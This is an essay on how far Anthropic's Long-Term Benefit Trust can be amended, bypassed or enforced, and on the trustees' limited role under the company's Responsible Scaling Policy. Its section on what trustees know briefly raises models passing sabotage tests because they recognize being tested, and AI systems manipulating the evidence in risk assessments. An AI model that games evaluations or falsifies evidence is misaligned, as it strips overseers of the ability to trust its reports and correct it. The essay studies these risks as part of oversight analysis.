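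The charter creates the Class T share and fixes its powers, including how many directors it elects and which company actions require advance notice to its holder. Anyone can order a copy of the charter from the state of Delaware. The Trust Agreement is a contract that governs the people who hold the share. It covers how they choose their successors and whom they must consult, and it can set conditions under which they must give up the share. The Trust does not have to file the agreement publicly, as loops points out.

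Stockholders could take away the trustees' power by amending either the charter or the Trust Agreement. An amended charter might let the Class T share elect one director instead of four, which would leave the trustees in office but with little power. Stockholders might instead amend the Trust Agreement to give the share, with its powers unchanged, to new trustees they prefer.

Under Delaware law, a company's board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of stock, that class also gets a separate vote. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so the trustees could ordinarily block an amendment that would damage that stock's special rights, unless something obliged them to vote yes. A trust agreement has no comparable built-in procedure, and its drafters can largely write their own rules for changing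 it.

### The 2023 failsafe

In 2023 the charter, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all followed the same rules for amendments that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. Morley and colleagues, who drafted them, listed three combinations of people who could approve such a change:

- the trustees and the stockholders together
- the trustees and the directors together, until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board
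- a supermajority of the stockholders alone

The trustees' power to agree changes with the directors had to expire at some point, because once trustees had picked most of the board, they would have been negotiating largely with their own appointees. Under these rules, every material change since then has required stockholder approval, so a friendly board could not, for instance, give the trustees a veto over training runs on its own.

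Anthropic called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe". The lawyers designed the required supermajority to increase over time, partly because the company would learn from experience how well the Trust worked, and partly because the commitment would need to be firmer as the technology became more powerful.

The failsafe lets stockholders step in if the trustees, who choose their own successors, go badly wrong. But stockholders would also lose money if the directors elected by the trustees held back a profitable model. Requiring a high share of the vote is a compromise between these concerns, and how well it works depends on the exact threshold and on who holds the votes.

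Stockholders could also have used the failsafe to weaken the Trust without ending it. The contracts it covered include the one that gives trustees access to company information, so a large enough majority of stockholders could have restricted what trustees could find out while leaving them their board seats.

### The older charter's thresholds

In 2023, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the voting thresholds for amending or abolishing the Trust. Stein-Perlman got the charter from the state of Delaware and reported them in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Stockholders could meet what the charter calls the "Transfer Approval Threshold" with a large share of all the votes, or with separate approvals from the founders and two groups of investors. Both options became harder one year after the Trust received its final increase in board seats.

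| Who had to approve | Before the one-year mark | From the one-year mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Single count:** all stock with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| **Or separate approvals from all of these:** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | A majority | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | At least 75% |

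Stein-Perlman dated the final increase to November 2024, so the stricter terms would have taken effect in November 2025, or later if the board took longer to determine that Anthropic had raised enough money.

Both the single count and the separate approvals left out non-voting preferred stock. The single count also left out any votes belonging to the Class T shares, so the trustees could not use their own shares to help defeat an amendment.

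The separate approvals could add up to far less than 85%. Suppose there are 1,000 votes, of which the founders have 400, Series A investors 100, other voting investors 300, and everyone else 200. Under the stricter terms, the single count requires 850 votes, while the separate approvals require 575: 300 from the founders, 50 from the Series A investors, and 225 from the other voting investors. Under the earlier terms, bare majorities of the three groups would have totaled 403. This invented example shows why the 85% figure alone exaggerated how hard the Trust was to change. However, the separate approvals required most of the founders to agree, so outside investors could not use them alone.

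Changing the charter's provisions on the Trust also required approval from at least 75% of the board. That was four directors on a board of five, or six on a board of seven, since five out of seven is only 71%. In both cases, two directors could block the change. Once the Trust had elected a majority of the board, its directors would have had more than enough votes to do so.

This gave the trustees strong protection against a charter amendment, as long as they chose directors who valued the Trust. Stein-Perlman doubted that the protection extended to the Trust Agreement, which was still secret.

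### The September 2026 charter and the 85% reports

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 to prepare for the listing. In that version, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the Trust. One clause allows the Class T share to become ordinary common stock, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes agree. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the Trust's own documents, and presumed that the Trust Agreement lets some large majority of stockholders dissolve it.

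The press has reported that holders of 85% of Anthropic's voting power can remove the Trust. This could be consistent with what loops found if the Trust Agreement obliges the trustees to consent to a conversion whenever holders of 85% of the votes demand one. The charter would still require the Trust's consent, but the trustees would have to give it.

The 85% figure might also come from the older charter, so it may be out of date. The September charter may be less of a change than it seems. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had already noticed a clause under which the Class T stock would exist until its holder chose to convert it, and another that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the holder in the meantime. Stein-Perlman thought this reading "seems crazy", because it was hard to reconcile with the article that let a supermajority amend the Trust's rights, and suspected a misunderstanding.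 The conflict would disappear if the Trust Agreement required the holder to vote as a supermajority directs.

On October 22, shortly before the listing, *Bilanz* reported in an article from *The Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic had still not disclosed the provisions governing the Trust. loops had hoped the company would publish the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement as part of the listing.

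Four days later, Anthropic's filing confirmed that the Trust might not last forever. KSL reported that the filing allows the Class T stock to end or pass to another holder, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the new holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions are lenient, so they are a weak substitute for the Trust. Neither KSL's report nor the filing's cover gives the vote needed to end the Class T stock.

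Some of the old rules must have changed, because Anthropic's new structure has no Series A preferred stock whose holders could vote separately. Employees may have gained a role instead. Popular AI describes their Class E shares as carrying a vote on "specified protections", which could include protections for the Trust as well as the dispute procedure for the designated director. That would strengthen Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

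### What an 85% rule would mean after the listing

Under an 85% rule, holders of just over 15% of the votes can keep the Trust in place. If there are 1,000 votes, its opponents need 850, so they fail if holders of 151 withhold their approval. The older charter measured approval against all outstanding voting stock, including shares whose owners did not vote, so not voting had the same effect as voting to keep the Trust.

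The result also depends on whether the founders' Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, counts. If it does and the founders want to abolish the Trust, they need another 34.9 percentage points from the Class A stockholders, who hold the other 49.9%. That is about 70% of the Class A votes (34.9 ÷ 49.9).

This calculation holds only if stockholders can still abolish the Trust with an 85% vote, if the rule uses the general stockholder vote, and if that vote includes the Class F share. The result would be different if the rule excluded the Class F share, as the old rule excluded Class T stock.

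| Situation under an 85% rule | Needed to abolish the Trust | Enough to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Class F counts and the founders want abolition | The founders plus about 70% of Class A votes | Just over 30% of Class A votes |
| Class F counts and the founders oppose abolition | Impossible, since Class A has only 49.9% | The founders alone |
| Class F counts but the founders cannot agree, so its votes follow Class A | 85% of Class A votes | Just over 15% of Class A votes |
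| Class F does not count, or has lapsed | 85% of Class A votes | Just over 15% of Class A votes |

If the Class F share counts, the founders can block abolition but cannot carry it out alone, so outside investors angry about a delayed model would need the founders' support to remove the Trust. But if the founders turned against the trustees, the share of Class A stockholders needed to save the Trust would double from about 15% to 30%.

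The seven founders also own roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares, which they could count toward the 70%. Unvoted shares would make the 70% harder to reach. If owners of a fifth of the Class A stock did not vote, the founders would need the support of about 87% of the Class A shares that were voted.

Share sales by Amazon and Google could also change who can block the founders from amending or abolishing the Trust. Their non-voting Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its entire 14.6% stake to the public, the number of Class A shares would rise by at least a fifth. A group with 31% of the Class A votes, just enough to block the founders now, would then have about 26% or less, which would be too little. The Class A stockholders' combined share of the vote would stay at 49.9%.

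### Mergers and other ways around the rule

A high threshold for amending the Trust would be of little use if Anthropic could remove the Trust through another transaction. The most serious possibility is a merger. Anthropic could set up a new company with no Class T stock, merge into it, and exchange everyone's Class A shares for shares in the new company. The trustees would then lose their power to elect directors, though public investors might barely notice a difference.

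Delaware law treats a merger as a different act from a charter amendment, so a special vote required for amendments doesn't automatically apply to mergers. The state's Supreme Court considered this in 1998, when Avatex planned to merge into its own subsidiary and eliminate its preferred stock. Some of the preferred stockholders won a separate vote because their charter protected them against changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Trust is much safer if Anthropic's charter and the Trust Agreement contain similar words.

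Without them, the founders could easily win the stockholder vote. A merger normally needs a majority of the outstanding voting power, and the Class F share provides 50.1%, so the founders would not need the support of 70% of the other stockholders.

The board also has to approve a merger, which gives the Trust more protection. With all seven seats filled, the three directors whom the founders can elect would need at least one Class T director to join them. The Trust would be less protected if a Class T seat were vacant, because the vote could then split three to three. If the chief executive's old power to break ties still existed, Dario Amodei might be able to push the merger through. But he could not use the extra vote if he had a conflict of interest, and he might have one because removing the Trust would increase his influence.

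Under the older charter, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before it sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total voting power. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% trigger but admitted that it might be costly for the company. Five days is very little time to find a new director, though it may be enough to warn existing ones or go to court. loops reports that the September 2026 charter also requires advance notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable model. This requirement makes sense because the company could otherwise move its most valuable technology elsewhere while the Trust kept its board seats.

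An outside buyer would face similar obstacles. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's charter is supposed to prevent this. Anthropic's directors could therefore reject a very high bid because they expected the buyer to abolish the Trust or abandon the company's safety work. The buyer could not bypass them by buying shares on the stock market, because even all of the Class A stock would carry only 49.9% of the general vote.

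Converting the Class T share is a less promising way to bypass the trustees because the charter requires the Trust's consent, as loops found. The converted share would be one ordinary share among billions, so trustees who valued their role would refuse unless the Trust Agreement obliged them to agree.

Anthropic might also try to enlarge the board without changing the Class T share. If it added four seats for the general stockholders to fill, the Trust would elect four of eleven directors instead of four of seven. Stein-Perlman at first thought the older charter left this loophole, because the article on the board's composition lacked the special amendment threshold. On a second reading, the clause against disempowering the holder of the Class T stock appeared to close it.

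### Enforcing the Trust Agreement

Enforcing the Trust, unlike abolishing it, means asking a court to make the trustees follow its existing rules. The 2023 agreement gave this right to the company and its long-term stockholders, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large a stake those stockholders needed or how long they had to hold it. The required holding period would presumably stop an activist investor from suing the trustees soon after buying a stake.

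If a trustee secretly took money from a rival AI company and then elected directors who would harm Anthropic, long-term stockholders could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to intervene without first assembling 85% of the votes. This right would be much less useful against trustees who had honestly elected cautious directors, because trustees don't break the agreement merely by doing something investors dislike.

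The trustees' legal purpose is open to argument, however. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* wondered whether this gives the trustees a positive duty to make sure the company turns a profit. Investors might claim that trustees who kept electing directors opposed to every new model were neglecting the pursuit of profit.

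The investors would probably struggle to win a lawsuit over a single delayed release, since a company can pursue profit and still decide that one product is too dangerous. They would have a better case if the trustees had openly decided that Anthropic should stop earning money altogether. Even a weak lawsuit could take up the trustees' time and make them more cautious, particularly if they had to pay for their own defense.

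If the trustees ignored clear evidence of danger because they were too friendly with management, an outside safety group could not use this right to sue them. It would have to persuade Anthropic or a qualifying group of stockholders to sue.

### Is the Trust powerless?

In May 2024, before seeing the charter, Stein-Perlman made the best-known argument against relying on the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* accepts that the trustees could elect directors and would eventually elect most of the board. But if stockholders could overrule, modify or abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent, the trustees might have those powers only until they did something stockholders disliked. The threat of abolition alone might restrain them.

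The argument next assumed that profit-minded investors might be able to assemble the required supermajority. Anthropic had not published the threshold, and Stein-Perlman thought that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control much of the stock. This turned out to be the weakest part of the argument, since Anthropic said later that month that neither company owned voting shares or would count towards a supermajority. The charter's exclusion of non-voting preferred stock is consistent with that statement.

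The listing has not given votes to them either, or to the chipmakers and other companies that bought Class N shares privately alongside the public offering. Zinner notes that some suppliers have rights under their financing and equipment contracts that their shares do not give them. Suppliers could use those rights to put pressure on Anthropic's management, but not to vote to abolish the Trust.

Amazon and Google could have invested billions in Anthropic without having a hidden way to stop the trustees. Investors often accept a small chance of losing everything in return for a good chance of a very large gain, and the two companies may have thought the Trust was unlikely ever to interfere.

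Stein-Perlman also suspected that the right to enforce the Trust Agreement could be a back door for the company or its stockholders. After the charter post, Stein-Perlman reported that an independent person had described this as a normal feature of Delaware law that mattered only if the Trust broke the rules. Stein-Perlman welcomed the explanation but had not verified it.

The argument's last premise was that Anthropic could easily have published a few percentages, so its refusal to do so suggested that the terms were weak and would look bad. The charter gave this suspicion only limited support. Its 75% threshold, rising to 85%, and its demanding board vote would not have been especially embarrassing to publish, though the separate approvals by founders and investors were less impressive. Stein-Perlman first called the absence of anything bad "a small positive update", and later tentatively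 judged the threshold very reasonable.

Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders opposed, but did not claim to have shown that the Trust was powerless or that it should have as much power as possible. The charter resolved part of this question, but it could not show what a private contract might require the trustees to do. Stein-Perlman therefore asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let a trusted outsider read it in confidence and report any serious problems.

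The new share structure changes who could threaten the Trust. In 2024 Stein-Perlman worried mainly about large outside investors, but under an 85% rule that counts the Class F share, investors could not abolish the Trust without the founders. A greater risk to the trustees would be a dispute with the founders while most Class A stockholders were also angry with the trustees, for example after a long delay to a profitable model.

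## The Trust's part in Anthropic's safety policy

Trustees who wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI would have a stronger argument if the company had already promised to stop under the same circumstances. Its Responsible Scaling Policy included such a promise from September 2023 until February 2026. Anthropic then replaced the promise with narrower commitments, and within about two months it had also given the trustees more say over how it assesses risk.

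### The 2023 promise

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each a set of protections against theft and misuse for models of a certain capability. Staff would regularly test models for dangerous abilities. If a model needed the next level of protections before they were ready, Anthropic would stop training or delay the release until they were. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels".

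On paper, a test result could therefore trigger a pause even if nobody in charge wanted one, but the trigger was less reliable in practice. The original policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) away from the danger point. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had not been designed to establish that margin and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. The company had also finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. By February 2026 it was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and it wrote that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

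The trustees had only an advisory role. The board consulted them before approving changes to the policy. They could not declare that a model had crossed a threshold or order the pause that was supposed to follow. If management broke its promise to pause, the trustees could at least cite the policy to the directors they had elected, which is easier than persuading a board from scratch that a model is too dangerous.

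### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic kept some firm commitments, including a promise to maintain its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, whatever other companies do. The gap between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such AI make a strong argument that not even a hostile state or a malicious employee could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is a set of projects, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical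 development work and systematic tests of its models' behavior. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop developing models if those projects run late.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it worried less careful rivals would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was blunter. He told *TIME* magazine, in remarks quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, that he saw little sense in one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

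Little is known about the Trust's part in this decision. The rules required the board to consult the trustees, but neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's public log of versions records what they advised. Until Chris Liddell joined on February 13, the three directors elected by other stockholders were a majority of the five-member board and could have approved the rewrite by themselves. If the board voted after that date, those three would have needed a fourth vote or a tie-break. The trustees might have supported the change, and they had reason to like one part of it, which gave them a power of approval over some risk assessments.

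Defenders of the change can point to GovAI, an AI policy research organization, which thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. A promise that Anthropic would have dropped when seriously tested would have misled the trustees along with everybody else. GovAI also valued the new public reports and goals, although these still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

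GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequately replacing them. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy of this kind, so its example had more influence than most. The timing also invites suspicion, because the company gave up the promise two weeks after writing that it was struggling to rule out a threshold.

The argument about careless rivals is much stronger against long pauses than against short ones. A company that stopped training for two years would very probably lose its place at the frontier and its influence over safety. It would lose far less by holding back a release for six weeks while engineers finished a safeguard. The 2023 promise covered both cases. Anthropic could have kept the commitment to short delays and dropped only the commitment to indefinite ones. It removed both, so trustees who want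 a short delay have to argue for it on the merits each time.

### When Anthropic must still delay

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. In an appendix, the company makes commitments that depend on the state of the competition. The last row of the table below shows the situation the appendix does not cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
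|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay its own highly capable models as needed until its protections match or exceed theirs |
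| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one of them cannot show that its models are safe | Nothing specific |

Anthropic rewrote its policy because it expected to be in the situation in the last row. The commitments to delay apply if it is far ahead or if everyone else is careful, and in either case it would lose relatively little by delaying. For all other cases, the company wrote only that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

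The commitments also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation. At that rate, one year brings two years' progress, so if effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 in a year, it would grow by a factor of 81.

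On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its listing documents that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had written a day earlier that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

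Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had done so by July 15. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the company's unpublished figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it by that date.

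Today, even a clear crossing would not oblige Anthropic to delay anything unless the facts about its competitors also fit, and they probably don't. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch in which Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Strong evidence that all of those competitors have contained the risk would be even harder to find. Anthropic judges both questions itself, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to answer them.

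### The trustees' powers under the policy

Anthropic has given the trustees several roles in the policy. They can reject decisions that require their approval and give their views on those that require consultation. On matters that require only notice, they are told what others have decided.

| Subject | The trustees' role | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report | Notice, after the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
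| A Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | Approval | The board and the trustees, who must both agree |
| Whether to have an outside review of a Risk Report | A right to demand one | The trustees, if they ask |
| Who carries out an outside review | Approval | The company proposes and consults the board, and the trustees must agree |
| Changes to the policy | Consultation | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
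| Safety plans and developments | Notice, through regular briefings | The company |

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, carries out the policy. Ordinarily, this officer and Dario Amodei make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company may then train or release. They must promptly send their decision to the board and the trustees. The policy gives the trustees no way to reverse a decision they disagree with.

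#### Marginal risk

The trustees' right to approve a Risk Report depends on how Anthropic argues its case. Suppose a new Anthropic model could help a small group make a dangerous virus, but three rival companies already sell models that would help just as much. The absolute risk from Anthropic's model is serious, but the marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what the other models already pose, may be small. Each of the four companies could use this argument to keep its own model on sale, even though the public would be much safer if all four withdrew theirs. Because the argument suits every company that uses it, it is reasonable to want someone without a financial stake to check it.

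If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to go ahead, it only has to add an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of going ahead. It needs the trustees' approval when marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, but the policy does not define a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of management's staff, decides how to interpret the policy and so may decide whether the trustees get a vote.

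Trustees also get no vote if management sincerely believes that the model is safe. An executive who concludes that the absolute risk is low has no need to mention rivals, so the report goes through as an ordinary one. This seems to have been the case in August 2026, when Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models to be low and METR agreed. If both had been wrong, the approval power would not have helped, because it covers only dangers that the company has admitted. Trustees who suspected a danger that management had missed would have needed to use a different power.

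#### Outside reviewers

The outside review is the best tool the policy offers for that purpose. The trustees have more power than the board over the choice of reviewer, because they can reject one they consider too friendly to the company, while Anthropic only has to consult the board. Anthropic gave the trustees their powers over reviews in version 3.2, on April 29, 2026, 15 days after the Trust's directors first became a majority of the board, although nothing published connects the two events.

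Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and neither they nor their organization may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report almost in full and can publish their disagreements. But the trustees cannot appoint a reviewer of their own, so a long disagreement over whom to appoint could leave the report without a reviewer. The policy also allows a requested review to be private, but it is unclear whether the company or the trustees would make that choice.

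The policy requires a review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. The trustees are among those who can decide whether a report leaves out too much. This clause will matter more now that Anthropic expects its models to reach that capability threshold.

A reviewer's findings are not binding, and they may arrive late. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trustees, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. In the ordinary case, the trustees might read an alarming review more than five weeks after learning of a decision that the chief executive had already made. If the report needed their approval, they could wait for the review before deciding, because the policy requires explicit approval and sets no deadline for their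 answer.

#### Changes to the policy

The trustees have kept the consultative role they had in 2023. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic must listen to the trustees' advice but doesn't have to follow it. It must publish the new version and a record of the changes by the day the new version takes effect.

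### If the trustees refuse

Suppose Anthropic decides in spring 2027 to release a model it rates as dangerous in absolute terms. Its main argument is that two rivals already offer the same abilities. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board approve the Risk Report, but the trustees refuse to.

The natural reading of the policy is that, after a refusal, Anthropic cannot take the step that the argument about rivals was meant to justify. A planned release would have to wait, and a further round of training would have to stop. Anthropic did not state this explicitly, though, and the policy contains no instruction to withdraw a model, shut down a training run or stop work on other models.

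The gap is more serious because a Risk Report describes models that were already in use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Customers might therefore already be using the dangerous model when the trustees vote. The trustees could argue that the company has to withdraw it, and management could answer that the refusal only prevents the next step. The text would give some support to both arguments.

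A model could also come out between two Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A significantly more capable model released in the meantime needs only an individual analysis of its risks, and the approval clause mentions Risk Reports but not these analyses. If one report appeared in mid-February and the company released a new model on March 1, the next report might not be due until mid-August. The trustees could then be voting on a model that had been on sale for more than five months. Managers who took the policy seriously would presumably go to the trustees earlier, but the wording does not require them to.

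If the trustees refused, management could rewrite the report so that marginal risk no longer played a major role, for example by arguing that new safeguards had made the absolute risk acceptable. This could be honest, and if the safeguards were real, the trustees would have achieved something useful. If they weren't, the trustees could demand an outside review of the new version and approve the reviewer. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is limited, so a sudden change of argument would look bad in public.

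Amending the policy would be more direct. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose deleting the approval clause, and the board could adopt the change after consulting the trustees, even if they objected. The new version could take effect the day it was published. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, most of them minor, so the procedure is evidently not slow. The company also warned investors on November 2 that it might rewrite the policy.

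In this example the board has already approved the report, which would otherwise have failed regardless of the trustees' refusal. The majority that approved it can also remove the clause. The trustees are protected only if at least one director in that majority thinks the model is acceptable but is unwilling to override the Trust. Such directors may well exist, particularly among those the Trust elected. A director might reasonably accept a close judgment about risk and still object to abolishing a safeguard for having worked.

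On a full board, that majority must include at least one Class T director. The trustees' remaining option would be to replace that director, which is slower and depends on the rules for that seat.

Finally, Anthropic could go ahead despite a refusal. It describes the policy as voluntary, and the text gives the trustees no right to enforce their decision in court. Doing so would mainly damage trust in management, among employees as much as outsiders. At least 200 employees see each final report unredacted, so the company could hardly hide what the disputed model could do.

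### Why Anthropic will not slow down alone

In essays from September and November 2026, Dario Amodei favors slowing the industry but rejects a general pause. The essays suggest what kind of request from the trustees he would be likely to accept. In the November essay, he treats the size of AI's risks as something developers can change by how they build it. One of the choices he lists is whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

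Trustees who wanted to keep one suspicious model from release could therefore appeal to chief executive Dario Amodei's own reasoning. The same appeal would fail if they wanted to stop all frontier training, unless they could convince him that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic has been more open to a pause that others would join. On June 4, three days after the company confidentially submitted its first draft listing documents, its in-house institute published *When AI Builds Itself*. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the paper reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and urged the world to keep open the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* reports that Anthropic would be prepared to slow or pause if other leading companies and governments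 accepted the same terms and outsiders could verify their compliance.

According to the paper, verification would be difficult because AI development leaves much less physical evidence than a weapons program. This makes the offer hard to test, since a company might never have to carry out a joint pause, whether or not it sincerely wanted one.

Anthropic's efforts to bring about common rules are better evidence than the offer, and that evidence is mixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap promises a policy framework on the speed of AI research, in addition to rules about releasing dangerous models. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, examined a leaked draft bill from the company and did not find it clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. He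 credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate.

Mowshowitz does not expect Anthropic to slow down alone, but he found one measure in the listing documents that it would adopt without waiting for its rivals: letting outside evaluators work inside the company. As he reads the documents, Anthropic's business is built around AI that helps to develop better AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The policy's most important threshold is supposed to catch this kind of work, so trustees who asked for a pause at the threshold would be asking the company to interrupt its main commercial plan.

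A pause would be expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which is almost twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Revenue grew by 45% in that quarter, so covering the commitments should take much less time, but only if growth continues. Anthropic could not count on that if it stopped improving its models while its rivals carried on.

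## What the trustees know and when they learn it

Suppose Anthropic's researchers discover in March that a new model can help design a dangerous virus, and the trustees hear about it in June, a month after customers started using the model. The trustees can still press Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it is too late to prevent its release. If someone has stolen a copy by then, withdrawing it may achieve little.

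In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). People still dispute exactly what happened, though an independent review also found a breakdown in trust. Those directors could at least question Altman at their own meetings. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, so they depend even more on what other people tell them.

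### Notice, access and verification

The trustees have notice of a danger if someone tells them about it, and access if they can read the evidence and question the people who produced it. To verify what they read, they must check it themselves or have someone they trust check it.

If Anthropic tells the trustees that a model passed a test for sabotage, they have notice of the result, and if it also sends them the test records, they have access. They still wouldn't know whether the model behaved well because it recognized the test. Finding out might take a differently designed test, run by somebody outside the original team.

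METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and agreed with its conclusion about the risk of the company's models automating AI research, but found the evidence for that conclusion inadequate. A trustee without technical help might have accepted both the conclusion and the evidence. The review is dated May 8, so the trustees would have had to wait more than two months after the report for this second opinion.

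Verification may also become harder. In its safety policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind its risk assessments and also be able to manipulate the evidence. Trustees would then need to know both what a test found and which AI systems had helped to run it.

### Who controls each source

| Source | Who controls it | Can the trustees demand it? | When it reaches them |
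|---|---|---|---|
| Charter notice | The company, under a duty in the charter | Yes, for the listed actions | Before the action, which need not involve training or releasing a model |
| Risk Reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | They must receive each report, but cannot order an extra one | After approval, possibly after release |
| Company briefings | Management | Yes, but the policy sets no dates | Possibly before training, with no guarantee |
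| Class T directors | Each director | They can ask, but cannot give orders | After the director finds out |
| Outside reviewers of Risk Reports | The company proposes them and the trustees approve them | Yes | After the report is ready |
| Staff concerns | Employees, through a process the company runs | No | At any time, or never |
| Embedded evaluators | The company and the evaluators, by agreement | Not under the safety policy | Possibly during training |

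The trustees' firmest right to advance notice comes from the charter, but it covers little that would help with a pause. Anthropic said in 2023 that the charter's "protective provisions", which give the trustees this right, cover actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. The examples loops found in the September 2026 charter are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Anthropic can train a model on its own computers, use it there and sell access to it without transferring it. The trustees would therefore probably get notice if the company planned to hand its best model to another firm, but not if it started training a better one.

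These notice rights predate the listing, and the charter has since changed. They also give the trustees only a warning, so the directors would still decide whether to stop a transfer.

### Reports and briefings

Along with each Risk Report, the trustees receive the internal feedback on the draft, but usually only after management has decided. The feedback may be the most useful part, because Anthropic asks its staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. A trustee can see where employees disagreed with the report even if the final version is worded confidently.

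A Risk Report does not have to cover a model that is still in training. It must cover all publicly released models, but it has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment (an AI system acting on harmful goals of its own) or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale research entirely on its own. Anthropic also reviews models before using them internally, but the policy does not require Anthropic to send those reviews to the trustees.

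The timing was better for the trustees in one respect under the 2025 version of the policy, because they received the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before Anthropic went ahead with a release. Anthropic doesn't have to issue the newer Risk Reports with each new model. These reports cover more ground than the older ones, which is more useful for long-term oversight than for stopping a particular launch.

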